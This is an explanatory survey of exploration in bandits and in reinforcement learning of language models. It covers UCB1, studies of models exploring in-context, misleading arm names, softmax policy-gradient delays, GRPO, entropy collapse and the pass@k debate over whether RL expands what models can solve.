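regret = Σ (μ* − μ(aₜ)), summed over t = 1 to T

A greedy agent tries every arm once and then always picks the one with the highest average reward so far. Suppose arms A, B and C each give a reward of 0 or 1, and B has the highest expected reward. If A gives 1 on its first try while B and C give 0, A's average stays above 0, so the agent never tries B again.

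UCB1, an algorithm from 2002 whose name stands for "upper confidence bound", avoids this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. After trying each arm once, it picks the arm with the highest index:

index = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds played so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried that arm. After the three opening rounds, every arm has a bonus of √(2 ln 3 / 1), or about 1.48, so A's index is 2.48 and the others' is 1.48. UCB1 picks A. If A now gives a reward of 0, its average falls to 0.5 and its bonus to 1.18, for an index of 1.68, while a growing bonus raises the index of B and C to 1.67. UCB1 picks A again. If A then gives a reward of 1, its average rises to two thirds and its index to 1.70, but the index of B and C reaches 1.79. UCB1 therefore picks B or C in the next round, although neither has yet given a reward above 0.

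An arm's bonus grows until the agent pulls that arm again, so UCB1 never permanently stops pulling any arm. The algorithm's expected regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

### Playing from a text history

Researchers have a language model play a bandit by describing the task in a prompt and asking it to choose an arm. After each round, they add the result to the prompt and ask again. The model's weights never change, so whatever it learns about the arms comes from the prompt. Without weight updates, the value estimates cannot diverge through bootstrapping, and learning about one arm cannot overwrite what the weights encode about another. Exploration during training, when the weights do change, raises separate problems.

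Unlike UCB1, the model has no built-in exploration bonus or table of counts. In every round, it has to estimate each arm's value and the uncertainty of that estimate from the text, then decide whether learning more is worth a likely loss. Its pretraining limits how well it can do this. The prompt also contains words and numbers that can influence the model but that UCB1 does not use, such as the names of the arms.

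### GPT-4 and the abandoned arm

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) ran an early systematic test in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all released in 2023. In their main task, the best of five arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the other four with probability 0.4.

The researchers built 32 prompts by combining five two-way choices. They described the arms as buttons or as advertisements, and did or did not mention the need to balance exploration with exploitation. They listed every past round or summarized how often each arm had been chosen and its average reward. They asked for one arm or for a probability for each arm, and for the answer alone or for step-by-step reasoning first. Most games lasted 100 rounds, and each main GPT-4 configuration played ten games.

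Total reward was a poor measure over so few games. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4's median reward was 0.63, on a scale where always choosing a worse arm averages 0 and always choosing the best averages 1. A version of UCB1 with a simpler bonus scored only 0.55. Yet in half of its games, GPT-4 never chose the best arm in the last 50 rounds, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a suffix failure. More rounds are unlikely to correct this, since an agent that no longer tries the best arm gets no evidence that it is the best. When they extended the game to 500 rounds, more than 60% of 20 runs failed this way, and GPT-4's reward fell well below that of the standard algorithms.

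UCB had suffix failures in 2% of its games and the greedy algorithm in 48%. Most of the greedy algorithm's failures are determined in the opening rounds. The best arm returns 0 on its first try with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four arms returns 1 on its first try with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or 0.87, so both should happen in about 35% of games.

GPT-4 failed about as often as the greedy algorithm but chose arms differently. With the basic prompt, it picked the arm with the highest average reward in only 52% of rounds, compared with 76% for UCB. Some other prompts made it almost perfectly greedy, but when asked for probabilities, it kept spreading its choices over all five arms until the end of the game. It therefore never abandoned the best arm but made little use of what it had learned.

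The only configuration that avoided both problems was GPT-4 with the buttons description, the hint about exploration, a summary of each arm's results, and a repeated instruction to reason step by step. It abandoned the best arm in about 3% of 40 longer games of 200 rounds each, compared with 12% when the researchers replaced the summary with the full list of rounds. They conclude that the summary was essential, but in 40 games the difference is about five failures versus one, which could be chance. The successful configuration also explored more than it needed to in games of this length, and its median reward of 0.54 was below the greedy algorithm's 0.60.

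A summary is easy to write for five arms, but much harder when the right choice depends on circumstances that change each round, because the model may never encounter the same combination twice. EVOLvE, a 2024 study by Allen Nie and colleagues, tested language models on such tasks and on ordinary bandits. According to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the models in that study also failed to explore without substantial help. Showing them examples of good exploration, or fine-tuning them on games played by an optimal algorithm, improved their play but did not make it competitive with standard algorithms.

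### Greediness, copying and the knowing–doing gap

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used the EVOLvE bandits to look for causes. They tested Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters in 50-round games.

Models of all three sizes were greedy, settling on the best of the few arms they had tried. With ten arms and reasoning before each choice, the smallest model tried four arms on average and the two larger ones tried 6.5. Without reasoning, all three tried about 2.5. They rarely tried a new arm after the tenth round. If the untried arms are no worse on average than the others, a model that tries 6.5 of ten arms never tries the best one in about a third of its games.

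The smallest model also tended to copy whichever arm appeared most often in its history. To test this, Schmied and colleagues wrote histories of random choices and repeated the last choice up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model picked the most frequent arm as much as 96% of the time, even when that arm gave low rewards. In UCB1, by contrast, a high count makes an arm less attractive because it shrinks the exploration bonus. A model trained to predict text has probably learned that recently repeated items are likely to recur. The 27-billion-parameter model picked the most frequent arm only 14% of the time, so greater size largely removed this failure but not the greediness.

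They then tested whether the largest model was greedy because it could not work out a better choice. They asked it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's index, and act on the result. It identified the arm with the highest index 87% of the time. Even then, it usually chose the best of the arms it had already tried (58% of the time in the paper's results and 64% in its introduction), and it chose the identified arm only 21% of the time. These two choices differ only when the arm with the highest index is untried, so the model had worked out that it should try a new arm but did not do so. The researchers call this the knowing–doing gap. A tabular implementation of UCB1 cannot have this gap, because the program that calculates the indices also picks the highest.

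Schmied and colleagues partly corrected these failures by fine-tuning the two smaller models with reinforcement learning, rewarding reasoning that led to good choices. This lowered the models' regret. For the 2-billion-parameter model with ten arms, it also raised the share of arms tried by 12%, after an initial fall. When the history contained few repetitions, the share of choices that copied the most frequent action fell from 70% to 35%, but copying remained common when there were many repetitions.

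Adding a reward of 1 for each untried arm during training worked better, raising coverage from about 50% to 70%. Training on 32,000 games played by UCB brought regret close to UCB's. This fixed the problem more completely than the method reported for EVOLvE, but it requires an algorithm that already solves the task.

Making the model try every arm at the start helped more than any other exploration method tested. With this change, the 27-billion-parameter model came close to UCB without fine-tuning. It could evidently use the results well enough once it had them, and its main weakness was collecting them.

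### Arms with meaningful names

The buttons in these tests were labelled with colours, which give little information about rewards, but real options usually have informative names. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) measured how much names matter in a three-armed bandit with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the open model OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, and Google's small reasoning model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model played ten rounds and received every arm's pull count and average reward before each choice.

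The researchers used four kinds of label:

- random strings, such as "f4tjo5"
- adjectives, such as "phenomenal", "typical" and "repulsive"
- ranks: "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward"
- names that call on knowledge of the world, such as "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert"

In the helpful version, the best arm had the most attractive name, and the misleading version swapped the names of the best and worst arms. The researchers presented the task as a farmer's choice of field, as a choice of clothes to recommend, or as a plain bandit whose arms had no names that drew on world knowledge. They ran each condition ten times. Repeating the experiments with different amounts of noise did not change the overall pattern.

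Regret here is a fraction of the worst possible, so 0 means choosing the best arm every time and 1 means choosing the worst every time. UCB1 scored 0.15 when the rewards had no noise. It tried each arm once, which added 25 + 50 = 75 to its regret out of a possible 500, and then stayed with the best. The rewards are so far apart that UCB1's exploration bonus, which never exceeds about 2.1 in ten rounds, makes no difference after that. A greedy agent that tried every arm once would also score 0.15, so the task tests little more than whether a model will try all three arms.

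These are the results for the plain bandit without noise:

| Labels | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks, helpful | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Ranks, misleading | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Adjectives, helpful | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Adjectives, misleading | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

With random strings as arm names, Qwen tried all three arms and did about as well as UCB1. With helpful ranks it did better, because its pretrained prior removed the need to explore and it chose the best arm from start to finish. With misleading ranks it mostly kept choosing the arm called "Highest Reward", received 25 each time, and tried only 1.7 arms on average. A tabular agent could not make this mistake, because its input does not include the arm names.

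OLMo's failures were partly the same as those found in small tabular tasks. In the farm version with random strings, where no label misled it, OLMo tried 1.4 fields on average and scored 0.47. An agent that picked a field at random and stayed there would score 0.50. OLMo settled on an early choice, like a greedy agent that doesn't first try each option.

Austin and colleagues treat any influence of the names as a departure from reward-driven behaviour. That seems too strict, since the prompt did not say that the names were arbitrary, and names like these are usually informative outside a laboratory. Qwen's regret was 0.00 when the names ranked the arms correctly and 0.79 when they did not. If the names are wrong in a fraction p of tasks, Qwen's average regret is 0.79p, so relying on them as Qwen did beats UCB1's 0.15 only if they are right in more than about 81% of tasks. Starting with the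 most promising name but still checking the others would only match UCB1 here, because trying each arm once loses the same 75 in any order.

### Negative rewards

The researchers also ran every condition with average rewards of −25, −50 and −75. These are the original rewards with 100 subtracted, so the differences between the arms are the same and UCB1 behaves as before. The language models explored much more:

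| Condition (no noise) | Positive rewards | Negative rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, bandit, misleading ranks | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| Qwen, bandit, helpful ranks | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| OLMo, bandit, misleading ranks | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| OLMo, farm, random strings | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Gemini, clothing, misleading world knowledge | 0.56 | 0.27 |

Qwen no longer benefited from helpful ranks and avoided most of the harm from misleading ones, because it now tried all the arms in either case.

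To find out whether the sign or the size of the reward was responsible, Austin and colleagues fixed the first choice to the arm with the most attractive name. They varied that arm's reward from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and recorded how often the model switched arms on its next turn. Qwen and OLMo switched far more often when the reward was negative. Gemini did so only in the clothing version with world-knowledge names. The size of the reward had no consistent effect.

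A simple tabular agent can behave in the same way. Suppose a greedy agent skips the opening round of tries and starts with a table of zeros. If its first arm gives a reward of 25, that arm has the highest estimate and the agent keeps choosing it. If the first arm gives −75, the untried arms have higher estimates, so the agent tries them all. The language models behaved as if an untried arm would give about zero. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from the way people usually write about rewards, in which a negative number means that something has gone wrong. The experiments do not test where the pattern comes from.

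Changing a reward from "points earned" to "points lost" may affect how much a model explores, even though the task is mathematically the same.

### Warnings in the prompt

Warning the models about misleading labels helped, but not reliably. In the plain bandit with misleading ranks, a warning alone lowered Qwen's regret from 0.79 to 0.47, and a warning with an instruction to explore lowered it to about 0.25. In the farm version with misleading field names, the warning alone raised Qwen's regret from 0.28 to 0.45.

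These prompts also hurt performance when the labels are right. With helpful ranks in the plain bandit, the warning and the instruction together raised Qwen's regret from 0.00 to 0.17. The instruction to explore also settles part of the decision that the bandit is meant to test. It works well here because trying every arm once is nearly the best strategy, but it wouldn't be with hundreds of arms and few rounds.

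### Larger models and longer reasoning

Increasing model size alone had mixed results. In the plain bandit with random strings, Qwen3-8B tried only 1.6 arms on average, while the 14B and 32B versions tried all three, so the larger models had largely overcome the ordinary exploration failure. With misleading ranks, regret was 0.95 for the 8B model, 0.49 for the 14B model and 0.79 for the 32B model. The difference between the 14B and 32B models may not mean much with ten runs each, but there is no sign that size steadily reduces the effect of labels.

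Gemini was the most robust of the three main models and matched UCB1's regret in most conditions. However, the researchers limited Qwen and OLMo to 150 tokens of reasoning per choice and set no limit for Gemini. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of extra reasoning from the effect of other differences.

Gemini was also not robust in every setting. In the plain bandit with misleading ranks, its regret rose from 0.27 with three arms to 0.60 with five, and it tried fewer than three of the five. In the clothing version with misleading names, its regret was 0.56 even with three arms. Its written reasoning from one of these games shows how the names misled it. The customer lived in a cold climate, and the best reward, 75, came from recommending a tank top. Gemini had received 50 from a midweight T-shirt and 25 from a flannel shirt. It wrote that it should balance exploring with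 exploiting, but ruled out the tank top as unsuitable for cold weather. A turn later it went back to the flannel shirt, writing that the shirt suited the climate and might be worth more than its results so far suggested.

This resembles the knowing–doing gap, since Gemini stated the principle and did not try the one untested item. But it justified its choice with a belief about clothes that is usually true. More reasoning will not necessarily correct such a belief, because the model can use that reasoning to defend it. A warning substantially lowered Gemini's regret, to about 0.18.

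Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, tested the effect of longer reasoning more directly by running eight models at low and high reasoning effort. In their task, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half the time. The player tests buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the biased one. Testing earns no reward, so the task separates collecting evidence from using it.

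An optimal player would succeed in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the study averaged about 61%, and the best models did about as well. To separate losses caused by poor evidence from losses caused by poor conclusions, the researchers calculated how often each player would have won by drawing the best possible conclusion from the evidence collected. Longer reasoning reduced the losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the losses from poor evidence by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model collected worse evidence, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one configuration.

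Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain this. One open model, gpt-oss-20b, used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens when choosing a button to test, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for its final answer.

The best way to collect evidence in this task is to keep testing the available button already most likely to be the biased one. A player can therefore do badly by switching too often, so this result is not clear evidence of greediness. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose buttons to test almost regardless of what it had seen. With extended reasoning, the button it tested after 15 rounds had on average a 61% probability of being the biased one. Compared with Schmied and colleagues, Guiomar and colleagues therefore support the broader conclusion that reasoning improves a model's choice of what information to gather less than its interpretation of that information.

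### Leaving exploration to an algorithm

Another approach uses the model's knowledge of the options but leaves the choice to a bandit algorithm. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, tried this with Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on tasks such as recommending films. They asked the model several times to predict each option's reward, and scored the option by the mean of the predictions plus their standard deviation. The algorithm then picked the option with the highest score, as UCB1 would, so the model could not work out the right choice and then fail to act on it.

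A version of this method had the lowest regret when the reward depended on the meaning of a text. In one such task, its regret averaged 2.6, compared with 10.2 for LinUCB, a standard algorithm that uses only numbers. When the reward was a simple linear function of numbers, LinUCB did best. Berdica and colleagues also found that giving numerical algorithms a vector representation of the text often worked as well as querying a language model, at much lower cost.

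The method is weak where a prior is confident and wrong, because the bonus depends on how much the model's predictions vary. If the model predicted a low reward for the tank top every time, the bonus would be close to zero. UCB1 gives its bonus to options it has rarely tried, however unpromising they look, and would have tried the tank top within the first three rounds.

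## Exploration when every token is an action

In the bandit games, each language model chose among a handful of arms, and its weights stayed fixed. Reinforcement learning updates the weights, and the model chooses among whole texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible answers of 100 tokens. UCB1 begins by trying every arm once, which is impossible with this many answers, and choosing tokens uniformly at random would produce almost entirely gibberish.

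The pretrained prior therefore determines which answers the model tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this prior makes the first reward reachable, but that answers far from the prior are mostly nonsense and earn nothing. Training therefore mainly reinforces good answers that the model was already writing. A better answer that the model writes very rarely can stay rare for a long time, as also happens in a table with two or three entries.

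### Small probabilities and small updates

A tabular policy-gradient agent usually stores a number θ(a), called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ exp θ(b), summed over all actions b

In a bandit, let r(a) be the average reward of action a, and J the average reward of the current policy. The policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to

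π(a) (r(a) − J)

The second factor is the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. The first factor makes the update small for any unlikely action, however good it is.

Suppose the right action has probability 0.001 and gives a reward of 1, while the only alternative gives 0. The gradient on the right action is then about 0.001, compared with 0.25 if the two were equally likely. With a learning rate of 0.4, the right action takes about 1,270 updates to become as likely as the wrong one. Starting from a probability of 0.1, it would take about 17.

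These figures are for an agent that knows the exact gradient, so they leave out the noise from trying actions one at a time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that with exact gradients the agent always converges to the best policy. After t updates, its average reward falls short of the best by at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the agent gives the best action during training. If c is 0.001, this bound is still 0.1 after ten million updates.

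The delay is much longer when the agent first comes to prefer a second-best action. Mei and colleagues give an example with three arms whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, where the agent starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Its average reward is 0.149, so both good arms have large advantages, but the second arm is five times as likely as the first, so its logit rises more than four times as fast. The agent soon chooses the second arm almost every time and needs more than 7,000 updates to switch to the first. If the first two starting probabilities are swapped, the agent is close to the best policy after 100 updates.

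Mei and Osband (2026) explain in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* why the agent gets stuck. As long as the worst arm keeps some probability, it pulls the average reward below 0.9, which gives the second arm a positive advantage. If the arms' probabilities are 0.001, 0.989 and 0.01, the average reward is 0.892. The first arm's advantage is 0.108 and the second arm's is only 0.008, but each logit's gradient is the arm's advantage times its probability, so the second arm's logit rises about 72 times as fast.

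Their remedy weights each action's contribution to the update between 0 and 1, based on its advantage multiplied by its surprisal, −log π(a). At their standard setting, an action with probability 0.001 gets a weight of 0.97 if its advantage is 0.5 and 0.03 if its advantage is −0.5, so rare bad actions have little influence on the update. In a table, this provably leads to the best policy, and the agent escapes from a bad start far faster than with the ordinary gradient. The proof does not hold when states share parameters, and Mei and Osband construct a case in which the agent settles on a worse policy because different states pull the same parameters in different directions. But on a bandit task where a neural network has to recognise handwritten digits, their method still recovered from bad starts faster than the ordinary gradient.

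The delay can grow much longer when there are several states in a row. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) designed a chain-like task with at most three actions per state. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all actions, visits every state from the start, and knows the exact gradient. Even so, if one key state takes T updates to learn, the key state two places later takes at least roughly T^1.5. If T were 1,000, the next three states, counting every second key state, would take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion updates.

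Li and colleagues constructed this worst case, and a different update avoids it. In a table, the natural policy gradient, which is related to PPO, in effect removes the factor π(a), and its convergence time does not grow with the number of states. But it requires knowing each action's advantage, and an agent that learns from samples cannot know this for an action it has never taken.

### Groups without a success

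Under a pass/fail reward, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. With eight attempts per group, the share of groups that contain both depends on the model's chance of success as follows:

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups with both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% |

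A lone success receives a large advantage of about +2.65, but at a success rate of 0.001 this happens in only one group in 125. Groups of 64 would contain a success 6.2% of the time but require eight times as many attempts, and the model would still need about 1,000 attempts per success.

Real training runs often have too little compute for that many attempts. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 competition maths problems for 450 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each. That comes to about 460,000 attempts, or 230 per problem. If the model's success rate on some problem had stayed at 0.001, it would have had about a 21% chance of solving that problem even once in the whole run. Training would likewise get no signal about an action that a model deliberately avoided.

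A language model can improve on such a problem without solving it in training, because it uses the same parameters for every problem. In the same experiment, 150 steps of GRPO raised the model's first-attempt accuracy on MATH500, a separate set of problems, from 34.5% to 74.4%, whereas a tabular agent would have learned nothing about problems outside its training set. Some of the model's gain may come from better formatting, since *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that formatting accounts for most of the improvement in short training runs.

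DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every attempt has the same result and draws new ones until the batch is full. According to Yue and colleagues, this takes about three to six times as many samples per batch. Resampling gives every update a useful comparison, but the model still learns nothing directly from the problems it always fails.

### Entropy collapse

Training also changes how varied the attempts are. The usual measure is entropy, which for a single token choice is

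H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy H is 1.39. If one has probability 97% and the others 1% each, H is 0.17. Raising e to the power of H gives the effective number of choices, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

The prior narrows the search, and training narrows it further. On one set of competition problems, Yue and colleagues measured an entropy of roughly 0.47 for the base model (the model before reinforcement learning), or about 1.6 effective choices per token. After training, the entropy was 0.22, or about 1.25 choices. If these are averages per token, the effective number of 100-token continuations fell from about 10²⁰ to about 4 billion.

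Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in training whenever nothing was done to preserve it, and that performance levelled off as it ran out. According to Leon Ericsson's summary of the paper (2025), which covers eleven models, entropy had fallen by 73% after the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the run. By then the models had made 76% of their eventual improvement. Cui and colleagues fit the relationship between performance R and entropy H with

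R = −a · e^H + b

where a and b are constants for a given model and training set-up. When H reaches 0, R can rise no further than b − a.

Entropy falls when training reinforces tokens that were already likely. Suppose the model has two possible answers and the right one has probability 0.9. Raising that probability to 0.95 lowers the entropy from 0.33 to 0.20. If the right answer instead has probability 0.1, raising it to 0.2 increases the entropy from 0.33 to 0.50. Cui and colleagues show that the change in entropy depends on the covariance between a token's probability and the change in its logit. This covariance was mostly positive throughout training, because the tokens that led to success were usually already likely.

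The clipping rule in PPO and GRPO adds to the effect. It prevents large changes by no longer reinforcing a token once its probability has grown by a fixed proportion, often 20%, within one round of updates. A probability of 0.5 can then rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms in maths training that entropy rises when this upper limit is removed and falls when the matching lower limit is removed.

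Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies that restrict updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running both methods in an open-source training library, gives average scores over seven maths benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
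| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Entropy late in training was more than ten times as high with KL-Cov as with GRPO. The larger model gained most on the hardest tests. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a US competition for school students, rose from 21.8 to 36.8. The guide claims improvements on every benchmark, but Clip-Cov scored slightly below GRPO on one of them at both model sizes.

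Later results cast doubt on whether entropy itself is the right target. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several methods and finds that those that preserve more entropy do not consistently score better. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the 7B model trained with it still solved 71% of MATH500. Low entropy can mean that a model assigns high probability to correct answers, so the fitted curve does not prove that losing entropy causes performance to stall.

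In the same study, a 7B model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% accuracy on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every attempt now failed, most groups gave no learning signal, and further training could not restore the model's accuracy. GRPO can therefore lack a signal when a model has stopped succeeding, as well as when it has not yet found the answer.

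### Changing the words or changing the plan

Token entropy is a poor measure of whether a model is trying different ways to solve a problem. Replacing "so" with "therefore" adds variety but doesn't change the approach. A random token in the middle of an equation usually ruins the solution. If each token independently had a 1% chance of being nonsense, a 1,000-token answer would be free of nonsense only about once in 23,000 attempts.

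The ε-greedy agent in DeepSea had the same problem, because independent random moves rarely add up to a new route. To explore a different plan, the model has to make one unusual choice, such as setting up coordinates instead of looking for symmetry, and then continue sensibly. Crude ways of adding randomness therefore achieve little. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that raising the sampling temperature, which flattens all the token probabilities, delays the collapse but does not prevent it. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) argues that huge action spaces and long answers make the problem worse, and restricts its entropy bonus to selected tokens.

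Working with tabular agents, Mei and colleagues point out a more basic limitation of entropy bonuses. An entropy bonus speeds up learning with exact gradients, but unlike UCB1's bonus, it rewards randomness even when the agent has nothing left to learn.

Semantic entropy comes closer to measuring variety in plans. It is the entropy over groups of attempts that mean the same thing. If eight differently worded attempts all conclude that the answer is 12, the semantic entropy is 0. If they split evenly over four conclusions, it is 1.39. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses semantic entropy to organise the training problems and treats tokens differently according to their importance. Semantic entropy can still miss a difference in method when two solutions reach the same conclusion.

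### What a model can solve in many attempts

Reinforcement learning clearly makes language models succeed more often. Whether it lets them solve problems that were beyond the base model is a matter of dispute, and most of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k. This is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If a researcher draws n attempts and c are correct, the standard estimate for one problem is

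pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten attempts and two successes, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem within many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Training has raised pass@1 from 11% to 45% but lowered pass@100 from about 93% to 50%, because the base model would very probably solve both problems within 100 attempts.

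Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and problems with images. For the run on 2,000 competition problems, which started from Qwen2.5-7B, the results were as follows:

| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
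| 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The last 300 steps raised pass@1 on the test problems by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. In another comparison, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model did not, but failed four that the base model solved.

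AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that the base model could guess, then read the reasoning behind its rare correct answers to the rest. They could judge the base model's reasoning on six problems, and five of those had at least one sound solution. Guessing also cannot explain the programming results, because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

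Loss of entropy accounts for only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. This is consistent with temperature varying a model's words more than its plans, because a higher temperature does not restore an approach that training has made very unlikely.

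Their data don't quite support their general claim that base models always overtake trained ones at large k. On MATH500, 150 steps of GRPO raised pass@256 from 96.2% to 97.2%, and it fell below the base model's score only after longer training. Even when pass@256 falls, the model may still be able to produce a solution. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, and a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a pass@256 of only 23%. The dispute is therefore about which problems a model can solve in a realistic number of attempts.

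### Evidence for and against new abilities

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper cited in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), argues instead that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what models can solve. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much larger training runs could overtake the base model. But since pass@256 fell steadily in their run, more steps alone are unlikely to be enough. If *ProRL* is right, something else probably matters too, such as the range of training tasks or how well training preserves variety.

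Some of the 2026 evidence supports Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examines 29 school-level maths problems that a small model got right after training but had got wrong before it when always picking its most likely token. With random sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. On average, 23.5% of its single attempts succeeded, so most groups of eight would include a success. Because reinforcement learning had many successes to learn from, these problems are weak evidence about what happens when successes are extremely rare. The same paper finds that longer training also modestly improves reasoning itself.

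Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, obtained a different result for tasks that require searching for information. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions, using a search tool and a reward for the exact answer. Some questions needed two independent searches. Others, called bridge questions, needed a second search that depended on the first, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The researchers gave each model 64 attempts per problem, with up to five rounds of interaction in each, and counted the problems it solved at least once:

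| 100 problems of each type | Base model | GRPO | Trained on expert examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no search | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 73 |

After GRPO training, the model solved five bridge questions that the base model had missed and missed one that the base model had solved. If training made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so the gain could be chance. The evidence that GRPO did better than training on expert examples is stronger, since the GRPO model solved nine bridge questions that the model trained on expert examples missed, and missed only one that the other model solved.

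Zhai and colleagues count a problem as new if the base model failed it 64 times, but a model with a success rate of 0.001 has a 94% chance of failing all 64 attempts. Their explanation is also closer to Yue and colleagues' view than their title suggests. They find that training shifted the model towards strategies it already had, and mainly improved how it used the information it found.

Reinforcement learning can still help a model solve multi-step problems it had almost always failed, by making its existing skills more reliable. Suppose a question needs two steps that each succeed 5% of the time. Both succeed in 0.25% of attempts, so 64 attempts would find a correct answer about 15% of the time. If training on other questions raises each step to 30% without teaching the model a new step, both succeed in 9% of attempts, and 64 attempts would almost certainly find a correct answer. This could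 explain why any expansion in what models can solve seems to appear in tasks with several dependent steps.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k they tested. The new solutions depend at least partly on the stronger model's knowledge, so this result does not show that a model can find them alone. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning itself can take a model beyond its base model if the training follows a curriculum.

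### Coverage

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, give a theoretical account of how much depends on the base model. They measure its coverage with the coefficient

C = max π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), over all prompts x and answers y

where π_ref is the base model and π\* is the best policy under a penalty for drifting away from it. If the best policy gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and the base model gives it 0.001, the ratio for that answer is 500. Roughly speaking, C is the number of answers one would have to draw from the base model to see a good one by chance. A large C therefore means poor coverage.

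Foster and colleagues distinguish two costs of learning. One is the number of answers that someone has to check for a reward, and the other is the number of answers that the model has to generate. Ordinary online training pays both in proportion to C. Algorithms that deliberately seek informative answers can make the number of checks independent of C, but not the number of answers generated. For any algorithm in their framework, that number is at least on the order of

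min { C, exp(R_max / β) }

where R_max is the highest possible reward and β is the strength of the drift penalty. Clever exploration can therefore save on expensive feedback, but it cannot avoid a long search if the base model almost never writes a good answer.

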